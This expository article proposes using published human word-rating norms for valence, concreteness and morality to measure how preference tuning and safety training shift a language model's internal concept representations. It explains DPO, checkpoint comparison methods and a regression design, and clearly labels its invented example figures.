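# Using human word ratings to study what safety training does to a language model's concepts

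## Human word ratings, preference tuning and ways to compare two versions of a model

For decades, psychologists who study language have asked people to score single words, for example on how pleasant *sunshine* is, how exciting *librarian* is, or whether anyone could see or touch what *justice* names. A rating norm is a published list of words with the average score people gave each word on one scale. Researchers use norms to choose matched words for experiments on memory and reading, and to estimate the mood of whole texts.

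A large language model also carries information about these words. It first learns from text alone, and its developers then train it further to answer helpfully and decline harmful requests. This further training changes what the model writes. It is much harder to establish whether it also changes how the model represents concepts such as *grief* or *betrayal*, and whether it affects some kinds of concept more than others. Researchers can use rating norms to sort the concepts before looking for changes. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of one model before and after preference tuning with the words sorted by human ratings, so the evidence has to come from related studies.

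### How a word gets its score

*Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) provides a standard set of emotion ratings. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the word's meaning is, arousal is how exciting or calming it is, and dominance is how much the word makes a reader feel in control.

The team recruited US residents as raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Each rater saw a web page of about 350 words, with nine buttons beside each word, and rated the whole list on a single dimension. The team asked raters to report how they felt while reading each word and to go by their first reaction. Each list began with ten calibration words, which for valence ranged from *jail* to *free*, so that raters would see the full range of the scale before using it.

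The team then discarded about 3% of the ratings, including those from people who had given every word the same number. In 9% of the completed lists, the scores correlated negatively with the group average, with words like *jail* rated as very happy. The team assumed these raters had read the scale backwards, so it reversed their scores. It dropped any remaining list whose correlation with the average was below 0.10. A word's published score is the mean of its remaining ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, and most words have 18 to 30 of them. For arousal, *librarian* scores 1.75 and *terrorism* 7.42.

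Raters agree more about some dimensions than others. Researchers often measure this agreement with split-half reliability. They randomly divide each word's raters into two groups, average each group's ratings separately and correlate the two sets of averages. Warriner and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.914 for valence and 0.689 for arousal. The two dimensions are also related, since very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. Separating emotional words from neutral words by valence therefore partly separates them by arousal too.

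Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, had raters compare words instead of scoring them on a scale, on the grounds that people use scales inconsistently. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most and least positive, which determines five of the six pairwise orderings. Each word appeared in eight different foursomes, and at least six people judged each foursome, giving at least 48 judgments per word. A word's score is the share of times raters picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The resulting NRC VAD lexicon (for the National Research Council of Canada, and valence, arousal, dominance) covers 20,007 terms. On the words it shares with the 2013 norms, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.81 for valence but only 0.33 for dominance.

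*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) expands the lexicon to 55,001 entries, about 10,000 of them phrases. For the new entries, raters returned to an ordinary scale, from −3 to 3, and chose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. The current lexicon therefore combines scores from two procedures. It also uses a different question from the 2013 ratings, which asked about the rater's own feelings. These differences will rarely matter for a coarse split into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant words, but they might for a fine ranking.

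Concreteness is the degree to which a word names something people can perceive with their senses. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman collected ratings of it in early 2013 for *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, using a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Their instructions explain concreteness by describing how someone could teach a word's meaning. A teacher can point at a couch, or jump up and down to explain *jump*, but can explain *justice* only with other words. Raters typed N for a word they did not know. The team started with about 60,000 words and kept the 37,058 that at least 85% of raters knew, most of which had 25 or more ratings. Although the instructions named all five senses, raters relied mainly on sight and touch, so they rated *deafening* as abstract.

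The two large sets above give one score per spelling. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) also has separate ratings for different meanings of ambiguous words, so some people rated *bank* alone while others rated *bank (money)* or *bank (river)*. The set is smaller, at 5,553 words, but it covers nine scales: arousal, valence, dominance, concreteness, imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture), familiarity, age of acquisition, semantic size and gender association. Each word has about 33 ratings per scale, and each person who rated a word did so on all nine. This makes the set convenient for holding one property steady while another varies. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compares several language models' answers to the Glasgow questions with the human averages, which tests the models' outputs, not their internal states.

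Moral content is less well covered. The usual source is *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* (Troche, Crutch and Reilly, 2017), in which 328 raters scored 750 English nouns on fourteen dimensions. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) took its morality item from that study and had ten language models rate words on it. For this item, raters stated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether they related the word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior". The rating therefore estimates how central morality is to a word's meaning, but not whether the word is morally good or bad, so a virtue and a crime can score equally high. The wording is also broad, since many rules have little to do with right and wrong. When Troche and colleagues grouped the nouns by their ratings, a group with *caterpillar* and *lizard* averaged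 1.8 on morality. The group with *love* and *trust* had the highest average, 4.8, which is not far above the neutral point of 4.

A moral word list is a different instrument. The best known, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, follows moral foundations theory, a proposal by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others that moral concerns fall into five families:

- care, as against harm
- fairness, as against cheating
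- loyalty, as against betrayal
- authority, as against subversion
- purity (or sanctity), as against degradation

A later revision of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. According to the documentation page *data_dictionary_MFD*, version 2.0 of the dictionary has ten lists, one of virtue words and one of vice words for each of the five foundations. Researchers compile such lists and then count how often the listed words occur in a text. The dictionary records a word's foundation and whether it is a virtue or vice word, but not how strongly moral it is, since a word is either on a list or not. A morality rating, averaged over ordinary raters, gives the strength but not the foundation or whether the word is a virtue or vice word. Researchers therefore need the lists to test whether training affects words about loyalty differently from words about harm, and the ratings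 to test whether it affects strongly moral words differently from weakly moral ones.

| Set | Entries | Rated for | Scale | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 words | valence, arousal, dominance | 1 to 9 | valence: *murder* 1.48, *happiness* 8.48 |
| NRC VAD, first version (Mohammad) | 20,007 terms | valence, arousal, dominance | 0 to 1 | valence: *nightmare* 0.005, *love* 1.000 |
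| Brysbaert and colleagues | 37,058 words | concreteness | 1 to 5 | *deafening* 1.41, *noisy* 1.69 |
| Glasgow norms (Scott and colleagues) | 5,553 words | nine properties | 1 to 9 for emotion, 1 to 7 for the rest | concreteness: *bid* 3.42, *bicycle* 6.81 |
| Troche and colleagues | 750 nouns | morality and thirteen other dimensions | 1 to 7 | morality, group averages: 1.8 with *lizard*, 4.8 with *trust* |

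Dozens of other norms exist, for properties from humour to smell. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) screened 3,056 articles and merged what they found with two earlier collections to create psychNorms, a free table of 292 norms in 27 categories. Most columns hold human ratings, but some hold other measures such as word frequency. The table saves a lot of work when sorting concepts, because a single row shows whether a word that scores high on morality is also rare, abstract or unpleasant.

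### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chat model in stages, each of which changes the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

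Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text to prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by another model. The model learns the format and manner of an assistant.

Preference tuning comes next. Its raw material is comparisons: two responses to one prompt, and a judgment about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then they train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

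$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of the other. What remains goes straight into the preference formula, and the loss is

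$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Term by term:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all such triples in the training data.
- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, the product of its token probabilities.
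- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability of the same response under the frozen copy.
- Each logarithm of a ratio is then a measure of how far training has moved the model towards a response (positive) or away from it (negative).
- $\beta$, often around 0.1, sets how tightly the reference holds the model. With a larger $\beta$ a small movement is enough to bring the loss down.
- $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that the preferred response wins, and $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is small.

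At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in brackets becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops by a larger factor.

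Neither objective contains a term for the model's internal states. The reference model constrains only the output probabilities, so training can change anything inside the model that helps to shift them. We therefore can't tell from the formulas alone whether preference tuning changes the model's concept of, say, *violence* or leaves it intact and changes which sentences the model produces from it, so this has to be measured.

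Safety training is the part of this process meant to stop harmful or misleading output. Developers often do it in the same stage as the rest of the tuning, using some comparisons in which the preferred response refuses a dangerous request or adds a caution, and others about clarity or correctness.

The choice of which two versions to compare determines which training stages could explain a difference between them. Companies that release weights commonly publish a base model and an "instruct" model, which are easy to compare. But the instruct model has gone through SFT, preference tuning and, in many recent cases, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It has also learned a chat format that the base model never saw. Any of these could cause a difference between the two. Comparing the checkpoint saved just after SFT with the one saved just after DPO isolates the effect of the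 DPO stage, because both have the same pretraining, SFT and format. Such pairs are scarcer, though the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the DPO data mixes safety comparisons with ordinary ones, unless someone trains a version with the safety comparisons left out.

### Comparing the insides of two checkpoints

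Paired checkpoints are two saved versions of one model, from before and after a given training stage. To compare them, researchers run the same text through both and record activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) explain the two kinds of word vector in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Every token has a static embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs, and the layers above turn it into a contextual embedding that depends on the surrounding words. Static embeddings already capture a fair amount of meaning. When Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the static embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small older model with 768 numbers per token, into 200 clusters, *horrible* was grouped with *disgusting* and *incredible* with *fantastic*.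 Researchers mostly compare checkpoints using contextual activations, with each word in the same sentences for both versions, because a word like *bank* is ambiguous on its own.

The simplest way to find a concept in these numbers is a difference of means. Take the average activation over texts where the concept is present, subtract the average over texts where it is absent, and the result is a concept direction,

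$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{present}} - \bar{h}_{\text{absent}}.$$

For valence, one group could be sentences containing words that people rated high, and the other could be sentences containing words they rated low. This is one place where the measurement uses human ratings directly.

Projection gives the position of a single activation $h$ along that direction, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. This yields one number per word, which helps distinguish a uniform shift from emotional flattening. In an invented example, *murder* is at −4 on a valence direction before tuning, *table* is at 0 and *happiness* is at 4. If tuning moves them to −3, 1 and 5, each word has become slightly more positive, but the differences between them are unchanged. Emotional flattening would instead move them to −2, 0 and 2, halving the model's response to emotional differences.

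Cosine similarity compares the orientation of two vectors and ignores their length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between a concept's direction before tuning and its direction after tuning shows whether the direction has rotated. In the flattening example, the cosine could stay at 1 throughout, so a high value does not prove that nothing changed.

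Two versions of a model can also be compared by their similarity structure, the table of how similar each concept's activation is to every other's. Hussain and colleagues compare such tables with the standard method, representational similarity analysis. They scale each word's vector to length 1, then multiply the matrix of vectors by its own transpose to get every pairwise cosine. They do the same for the second set of vectors, then take the entries above the diagonal from both tables and compute their Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. The 750 nouns with morality ratings would give 280,875 pairs. Hussain and colleagues compared word vectors from text, behaviour and brain recordings, but the same method works unchanged for checkpoints. Rotating the whole space or stretching it uniformly doesn't affect the result. Adding the same vector to every activation does, so many researchers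 subtract the average activation first.

The same paper uses linear probes, which are regressions that predict a word's human rating from its vector. A probe's score is the share of variance in the ratings that it explains on words it was not trained on. Fitting a separate probe to each checkpoint estimates how much information about valence or concreteness is linearly readable from that checkpoint's activations. Applying the earlier checkpoint's probe to the later one is a stricter test, because it checks whether the information is still encoded along the same direction.

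Directions and probes require someone to choose the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of learned directions, or features. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. By applying the same dictionary to both checkpoints, they can look for features that are active more or less often after tuning. However, a dictionary trained on the earlier checkpoint may rebuild the later one's activations badly, so a feature that seems to have faded may still be present in a form the dictionary doesn't capture.

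## The case for sorting concepts by human ratings

A research team that wants to know whether safety training changes a model's moral concepts more than its other concepts first has to decide which concepts are moral. If it writes its own list, it might choose *murder*, *theft* and *honesty* as moral words and *spoon*, *river* and *table* as non-moral ones. The moral words in a list like this are also more abstract and more emotional, and either property could explain why they changed more. If the team then revises the list after seeing initial results, for example by dropping *honesty* or adding *prison*, it can create a difference without meaning to.

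With published ratings, the team doesn't make most of these decisions itself. Warriner and colleagues released their valence scores in 2013 and Troche and colleagues their morality scores in 2017, years before anyone trained today's models, and the raters had no stake in what tuning would change. The raters also agreed with each other. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistent raters' scores are, was 0.91 for morality, higher than for 12 of the other 13 dimensions.

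Ratings also capture differences of degree that all-or-nothing labels miss. In an earlier study of 400 nouns, Troche and colleagues treated concreteness as two categories. They later saw this as a weakness, and for the 750-noun set they added words of middling concreteness, such as *damage*. If a rating is normally distributed and a word's shift rises linearly with it, splitting the words at the median lowers the correlation between rating and shift by about a fifth and the explained variance by more than a third.

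Human ratings are also available for thousands of words. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses 9,966 words from the psychNorms table, chosen so that as many as possible have scores on all 58 properties. With that many words, a team can compare pleasant and unpleasant ones of equal frequency and concreteness, which it can't do with a hand-made list of thirty.

Ratings are useful even to a team that starts with no hypothesis about morality or emotion. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked about a thousand word concepts while a model went through reinforcement learning. For each concept, they recorded the average direction of its activations and how widely the activations spread around that direction. A small subset of concepts became more tightly concentrated at particular layers, while most barely changed. A researcher who reads through that subset to see what its concepts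 have in common will probably see a theme, even if there isn't one. Comparing the subset with ratings that other people made for other purposes is a stricter test, because a match is much less likely to occur by chance.

The team still has some freedom, because it chooses which norms and controls to use. An average rating can also hide disagreement. *Beyond concreteness* points out that people consistently rate *banana* as concrete and *freedom* as abstract, but disagree sharply about *game* and *side*, which have both a physical and an abstract reading. A score in the middle of the scale may therefore mean that raters found the word moderately concrete, or that they were thinking of different meanings. The analysis should include the spread of each word's ratings as well as the average.

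### The nearest studies

Nobody appears to have compared checkpoints in this way, so the design below is a proposal, though most of its parts have already worked elsewhere.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, came closest. They asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third, used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map of 128 objects, and compared each map with one built from human judgments. In one analysis, they used nine properties of each object to predict how far it sat from its position in the human map. More concrete and more typical objects sat closer, and objects whose names had several meanings sat further away. In another, they compared checkpoints from the OLMo, Instella and Llama families and found that the maps became more human-like after SFT and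 after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had less effect. They did not combine the two analyses, which would have shown whether DPO moved concrete objects more than abstract ones. Their maps also come from the models' answers, so a model that had only become better at following instructions could look as though its concepts had improved.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used a method that carries over almost directly to studying safety training. They measured how far the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the surrounding sentence changed, and related each word's movement to its concreteness rating. This movement comes from context rather than training. They used only base models because they expected instruction tuning to shift the representations, which is the shift a checkpoint comparison would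 measure.

Researchers have also used human ratings to measure how training changes a model. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly people experience words through each sense and through bodily action. They then asked the original and tuned versions to rate new words. Training greatly improved performance overall, but unevenly across words. How well the original model did on a word had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well the tuned model did, so tuning can rearrange a model's answers word by word. The study is weaker evidence about preference tuning, because the model was trained on the ratings themselves.

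For moral meaning there is a precedent from the history of English. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, used word vectors fitted to books from each decade between 1800 and the 1990s. They averaged the modern vectors of 1,930 words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary to get a moral reference point, and those of 1,200 words of near-average valence to get a neutral one. If a word lies at distance $d_m$ from the moral point and $d_n$ from the neutral point, its moral relevance is

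$$p(\text{moral}) = \frac{e^{-d_m}}{e^{-d_m} + e^{-d_n}}.$$

Researchers have identified the decade in which a word such as *discrimination* took on its moral sense, and used concreteness ratings to show that the words around it became more abstract at that time. The proposed design is similar, but it compares checkpoints instead of decades.

### Choosing the checkpoints

The team tunes a single SFT checkpoint with DPO on preference data that includes safety comparisons, then compares the model before and after. It also does two control runs from the same checkpoint, one that repeats the tuning with a different random seed and one that uses preference data with no safety content.

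An academic group could easily do three short tuning runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports 297 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, tuned by SFT, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO to study the model's party-political preferences. The data came in eleven mixtures, in steps of 10%. A team could vary the share of safety comparisons in the same way. A shift that grows steadily with the safety share would be much more convincing than a difference between two runs. Every run should start from the same checkpoint, because the effect of a training stage depends on what came before it. Along one training path in the same experiments, the model ended up with the same party preference whether the final stage used the 0% mixture or a mixture of 80% or more.

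The best choice is a fully open model, one whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) names Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus as examples. With the training data, the team can check whether it included the rating lists and count how often each word occurs in the preference comparisons.

### Choosing the words

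Each word needs a score on every scale in the analysis. A study of valence and concreteness can use thousands of words, but adding morality limits it to at most the 750 nouns in the morality set. It therefore can't cover verbs such as *betray* or adjectives such as *cruel*. The nouns are fairly common, averaging about 51 occurrences per million words. It makes sense to run both a large analysis of valence and concreteness and a small one that adds morality.

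A language model could supply the missing morality ratings for a secondary check, but not for the main result. Conde and colleagues found that models estimate word familiarity well. Their estimates correlated at 0.8 with human ratings, and at 0.9 after fine-tuning on some of those ratings. Morality looks less promising. Kriegmair and Wulff separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its treatment of particular words, and found that this general tendency varied unusually widely between models for morality. Model-made ratings also lack the main advantage of norms, which is that they come from people.

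The groups of words should then match on frequency, length, the age at which people learn the word, and number of tokens, because these could affect activations but aren't being studied. Token counts are easy to overlook, but an average of two tokens' activations may behave differently from a single activation. Conde and colleagues note that Llama 3 encodes *picture* as one token but *picnic* as two.

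*LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) is free software for the matching. The user defines the groups and sets how closely the words must match, for example requiring the same number of letters and a frequency within 0.2 on the Zipf scale. That scale is the base-10 logarithm of occurrences per billion words, so one word can be up to about 1.6 times as common as another. The program picks a random word from one group and looks for unused words in the other groups that match it. If any group has no match, it discards the word and tries another. Token counts are not built in, but users can add them as a column. If users publish their code and random seed, anyone can regenerate the same list, or draw a new one to the same specification and see whether the result holds.

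Matching works well for valence and concreteness. Taylor and colleagues reproduced the design of an earlier experiment that crossed three levels of emotion with two of concreteness, with 45 words in each of the six groups. Morality is harder to isolate because words that people rate as moral also tend to be rated as emotional. Troche and colleagues sorted their nouns into sixteen clusters. Every cluster that averages above 3.5 on morality averages at least 3.9 on emotion, and every cluster below 2.5 on morality averages 2.4 or less on emotion. Strongly moral words with low emotion ratings are therefore scarce, and strict matching would discard most of the 750 nouns. The main analysis should keep every word and adjust for these properties by regression. The matched groups can then be used to check whether the result depends on how the regression adjusts for them.

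### Measuring how far a word moved

In the models discussed here, the activation for a word reflects only the text up to and including that word, so the word should come at the end of a short neutral sentence. Hu and colleagues asked the model to think of "the following concept", put the word just before the full stop, and averaged the activations when a word had several tokens. They used other sentences to draw attention to a word's category or to the feelings it evokes. For a study of emotion, a sentence that mentions feelings would be a poor default because it could bring out the property being tested. Averaging over several neutral wordings would reduce the influence of any one of them.

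Running the same sentences through both checkpoints gives each word an activation from before tuning, $h_i^{\text{pre}}$, and one from after, $h_i^{\text{post}}$. The team can then calculate the size of the change in the word's similarities. Let $s_i$ be the list of cosines between word $i$ and every other word, 749 of them in the three-way study. Then

$$D_i = 1 - \rho\left(s_i^{\text{pre}}, s_i^{\text{post}}\right),$$

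where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. $D_i$ is 0 if the word's neighbours stay in the same order from nearest to furthest, and grows as that order changes. One complication is that *table* will get a positive score if *murder* moves and *table* does not, since the similarity between them has changed. Measuring every word against a fixed set of neutral words, like the ones that gave Ramezani and colleagues their neutral reference point, should reduce this problem.

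$D_i$ has no sign. To find out which way a word moved, the team projects its change onto a concept direction:

$$S_i = \frac{\left(h_i^{\text{post}} - h_i^{\text{pre}}\right)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

For valence, the team computes the direction $v$ at the earlier checkpoint, using words that it excludes from the test. A direction of this kind is a reasonable tool for valence but not yet for arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), words' positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. Morality ratings do not separate virtues from crimes, so a moral direction running from low-rated words to high-rated words would not separate them either.

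The two measures can disagree completely. A uniform shift towards pleasant makes every $S_i$ positive but leaves every $D_i$ at zero, once the team has subtracted the average activation. If tuning moves *murder* up and *happiness* down by equal amounts, the average $S_i$ is zero although both words have changed. Hu and colleagues found such a split halfway through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Concreteness had almost no relation to how far context moved a word (a correlation of 0.07), but more concrete words moved in clearly more similar directions (a correlation of −0.32 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction). Researchers who measured only distance would have concluded that concreteness hardly matters.

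### The regression

For word $i$, let $V_i$, $C_i$ and $M_i$ be its valence, concreteness and morality ratings, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team fits

$$D_i = b_0 + b_1V_i + b_2V_i^2 + b_3C_i + b_4M_i + b_5V_iM_i + b_6C_iM_i + b_7V_iC_i + g\cdot z_i + e_i,$$

and then fits the same equation with $S_i$ on the left. The list $z_i$ holds the control properties with their own coefficients $g$, and $e_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The squared term is there because tuning might affect *murder* and *happiness* alike while leaving *table* alone, a pattern that a straight line through valence would miss.

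| Coefficient | With size of change, $D$ | With movement along the valence direction, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$, intercept | change in a word with average ratings | movement of a word with average ratings; a uniform shift in tone appears here |
| $b_1$, valence | negative: unpleasant words change more | negative: emotional flattening |
| $b_2$, squared valence | positive: words at both extremes change more than neutral ones | positive: both extremes become more pleasant relative to neutral words |
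| $b_3$, concreteness | negative: abstract words change more | negative: abstract words become more pleasant relative to concrete ones |
| $b_4$, morality | positive: moral words change more | negative: moral words become less pleasant |
| $b_5$, valence × morality | negative: morality matters more among unpleasant words | negative: flattening is stronger among moral words |
| $b_6$, concreteness × morality | negative: morality matters more among abstract words | negative: abstract moral words become more pleasant than the separate effects predict |
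| $b_7$, valence × concreteness | negative: unpleasantness matters more among concrete words | negative: flattening is stronger among concrete words |

The effects of valence, concreteness and morality alone (rows $b_1$, $b_3$ and $b_4$) apply to words that are average on the other ratings. The same equation can test for moralizing if the outcome is movement along the moral direction. A positive intercept would then mean that even words of average morality had moved towards the moral end, and a positive $b_4$ would mean that the gap between moral and non-moral words had widened.

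Human ratings also make the test for flattening more reliable. If a team instead sorted words by their position on the model's own valence direction before tuning, the most extreme words would usually appear to move inwards, even if tuning did nothing to emotion. Measurement error makes some words look more extreme than they are before tuning, and because the shift is the later position minus the earlier one, the same error makes those words appear to move back. Errors in human ratings have no such connection to errors in the model's activations, so a negative $b_1$ is much better evidence of real flattening when words are sorted by human ratings.

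Besides the matched properties and the spread of ratings, $z_i$ should include how many close neighbours a word has. Hu and colleagues found that context moved words with many close neighbours less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. $z_i$ should also include a word's number of meanings, given what Studdiford and colleagues found about ambiguous words.

With this many terms and only 750 nouns, a regression can fit accidents of the sample. The team should therefore estimate the coefficients on about 80% of the words and predict the shifts of the rest, then repeat this until every word has been in the test portion. The ratings matter to the extent that they improve these predictions over a regression with the control properties alone. Near-synonyms should stay in the same portion, because a regression fitted to the shift of *grief* will predict the shift of *sorrow* well for reasons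 unrelated to valence. Ordinary significance tests also assume that the words are independent, but they are not, because every similarity involves two words. One remedy is to shuffle the ratings among words of similar frequency a thousand times and count how often the shuffled ratings predict the shifts as well as the real ones. Ramezani and colleagues similarly repeated their test at 1,000 sets of random dates. The drop in concreteness at the real dates was more than five standard deviations larger than the average at the random ones.

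### What the control runs are for

Two training runs with different seeds differ in the order of the training examples and other random details. If the word-by-word shifts from the two runs barely correlate, most of the shift is random, and no rating could predict it. A correlation of, say, 0.6 would mean there is a stable pattern to explain.

A stable pattern could still come from preference tuning in general. For example, abstract words might move more under any further training. To control for this, the team subtracts each word's shift in the run without safety content from its shift in the safety run, then fits the regression to the difference. This works provided that both runs use the same number of comparisons, of similar length, with the same $\beta$ and number of steps.

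Even then, words like *murder* might shift simply because the model saw them more. Safety data contains many requests about weapons and killing, so such words occur far more often in it than in comparisons about cooking or code. Counting each word's occurrences in the preference data partly controls for this. A better control would include harmless comparisons on the same subjects, such as questions about crime novels or the history of war, in which the preferred response is just the clearer one. Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect this control to make a difference, since their results suggest that the training task can matter as much as the subject. When they trained a model on sensory ratings in a question-and-answer format, its pattern of successes and failures had a correlation of 0.66 with the original model's, compared with −0.05 when they trained on the ratings directly.

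### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the team sorts its nouns into four matched groups and finds these average values of $D$. All the figures are invented.

| | Non-moral words | Moral words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Negative words | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Neutral, non-moral words such as *table* shift by 0.10, which is the baseline. Being negative adds 0.04 and being moral adds 0.06. If these effects simply added up, negative moral words such as *murder* would shift by 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.20. They shift by 0.30, and the extra 0.10 is the interaction, which would appear in the regression as a negative $b_5$.

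A team that had sorted its words only into moral and non-moral would have missed this. With groups of equal size, it would report averages of 0.23 and 0.12 and conclude that moral concepts shift by 0.11 more, when the true difference is 0.06 for neutral words and 0.16 for negative ones. The reported difference also depends on the mix of neutral and negative words. If 80% of the moral words but only 20% of the non-moral ones were negative, it would rise to about 0.16 with no change in the model.

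An interaction can also appear because the analysis adds effects that actually multiply. Here negativity multiplies the baseline shift by 1.4 and morality multiplies it by 1.6, so multiplying both effects would give a shift of 0.224 for the last group. The observed shift is 0.30, so an interaction remains, though it is smaller.

Now suppose that preference tuning without safety content gives 0.08 for neutral non-moral words, 0.11 for negative non-moral words, 0.12 for neutral moral words and 0.17 for negative moral words. Adding the separate effects of negativity and moral content would give 0.15 for the last group, so this tuning produces an interaction of 0.02 by itself. That leaves 0.08 to attribute to the safety comparisons.

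The team needs enough words in each group to detect an effect of this size. If shifts within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each group has $n$ words, the standard error of the interaction in the safety run is about $2 \times 0.10/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 words per group, the standard error is 0.04, so an interaction of 0.10 would be fairly clear. With 10 words per group, it is 0.063, and the same interaction could easily be due to chance. The 750 nouns would have to include enough emotionally neutral words with high morality ratings, which is the hardest group to fill because morality and emotion overlap.

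## The objection that human ratings are the wrong measure for a model

People rate *sunshine* as pleasant partly because they have felt it. A language model has only processed text about sunshine, and it could organise words by properties that nobody has thought to rate. In that case, the words people find unpleasant might be as arbitrary a group for the model as words that start with B.

How much this objection matters depends on how researchers use the ratings. If they only sort words by rating and then measure how far each word moved, the model doesn't need an internal counterpart of valence. But they may get a null result they can't interpret, because tuning might have changed nothing or might have changed the model in ways the ratings miss. Measuring movement along a valence direction also requires that the model have such a direction.

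### Whether models have the dimensions that people rate

Traces of the rated dimensions appear even in static embeddings, before the model takes context into account. Grindrod and Grindrod compared the ratings in each of their 200 clusters of RoBERTa tokens with those in 100,000 random sets of words of the same size. Sixty clusters had an unusual mix of concreteness ratings, and 27 had an unusual mix of valence ratings. In the cluster that contains *horrible* and *disgusting*, 79% of the rated words had a valence below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words. But a cluster can have unusual ratings for a property it isn't about. One cluster of medical terms, for example, had unusual ratings for how taboo its words are.

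*Where meaning lives* provides much broader evidence, from linear probes fitted at every layer of ten models for 58 properties of words. About half of the properties were human ratings, and the rest were measures like word frequency and people's reaction times. Frequency was generally easiest to read from early layers, while valence and concreteness were easiest to read from later ones. Morality was not among the 58 because the researchers only used properties with scores for more than 4,600 words.

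They also found that the layer where a property seems to be located depends heavily on how one obtains the activations. They tried giving the model the word alone, putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and averaging over 50 web sentences that contain it. For every property, probes did better when the word appeared in context. Isolated words also gave sharper peaks, in later layers, whereas with context the probes stayed at 80–90% of their best score through much of the network. These differences were about as large as the differences between models. The final layer was never the best one. A team that took isolated words from the final layer of two checkpoints could therefore conclude that tuning had erased valence when it had only changed which layer is best for reading it.

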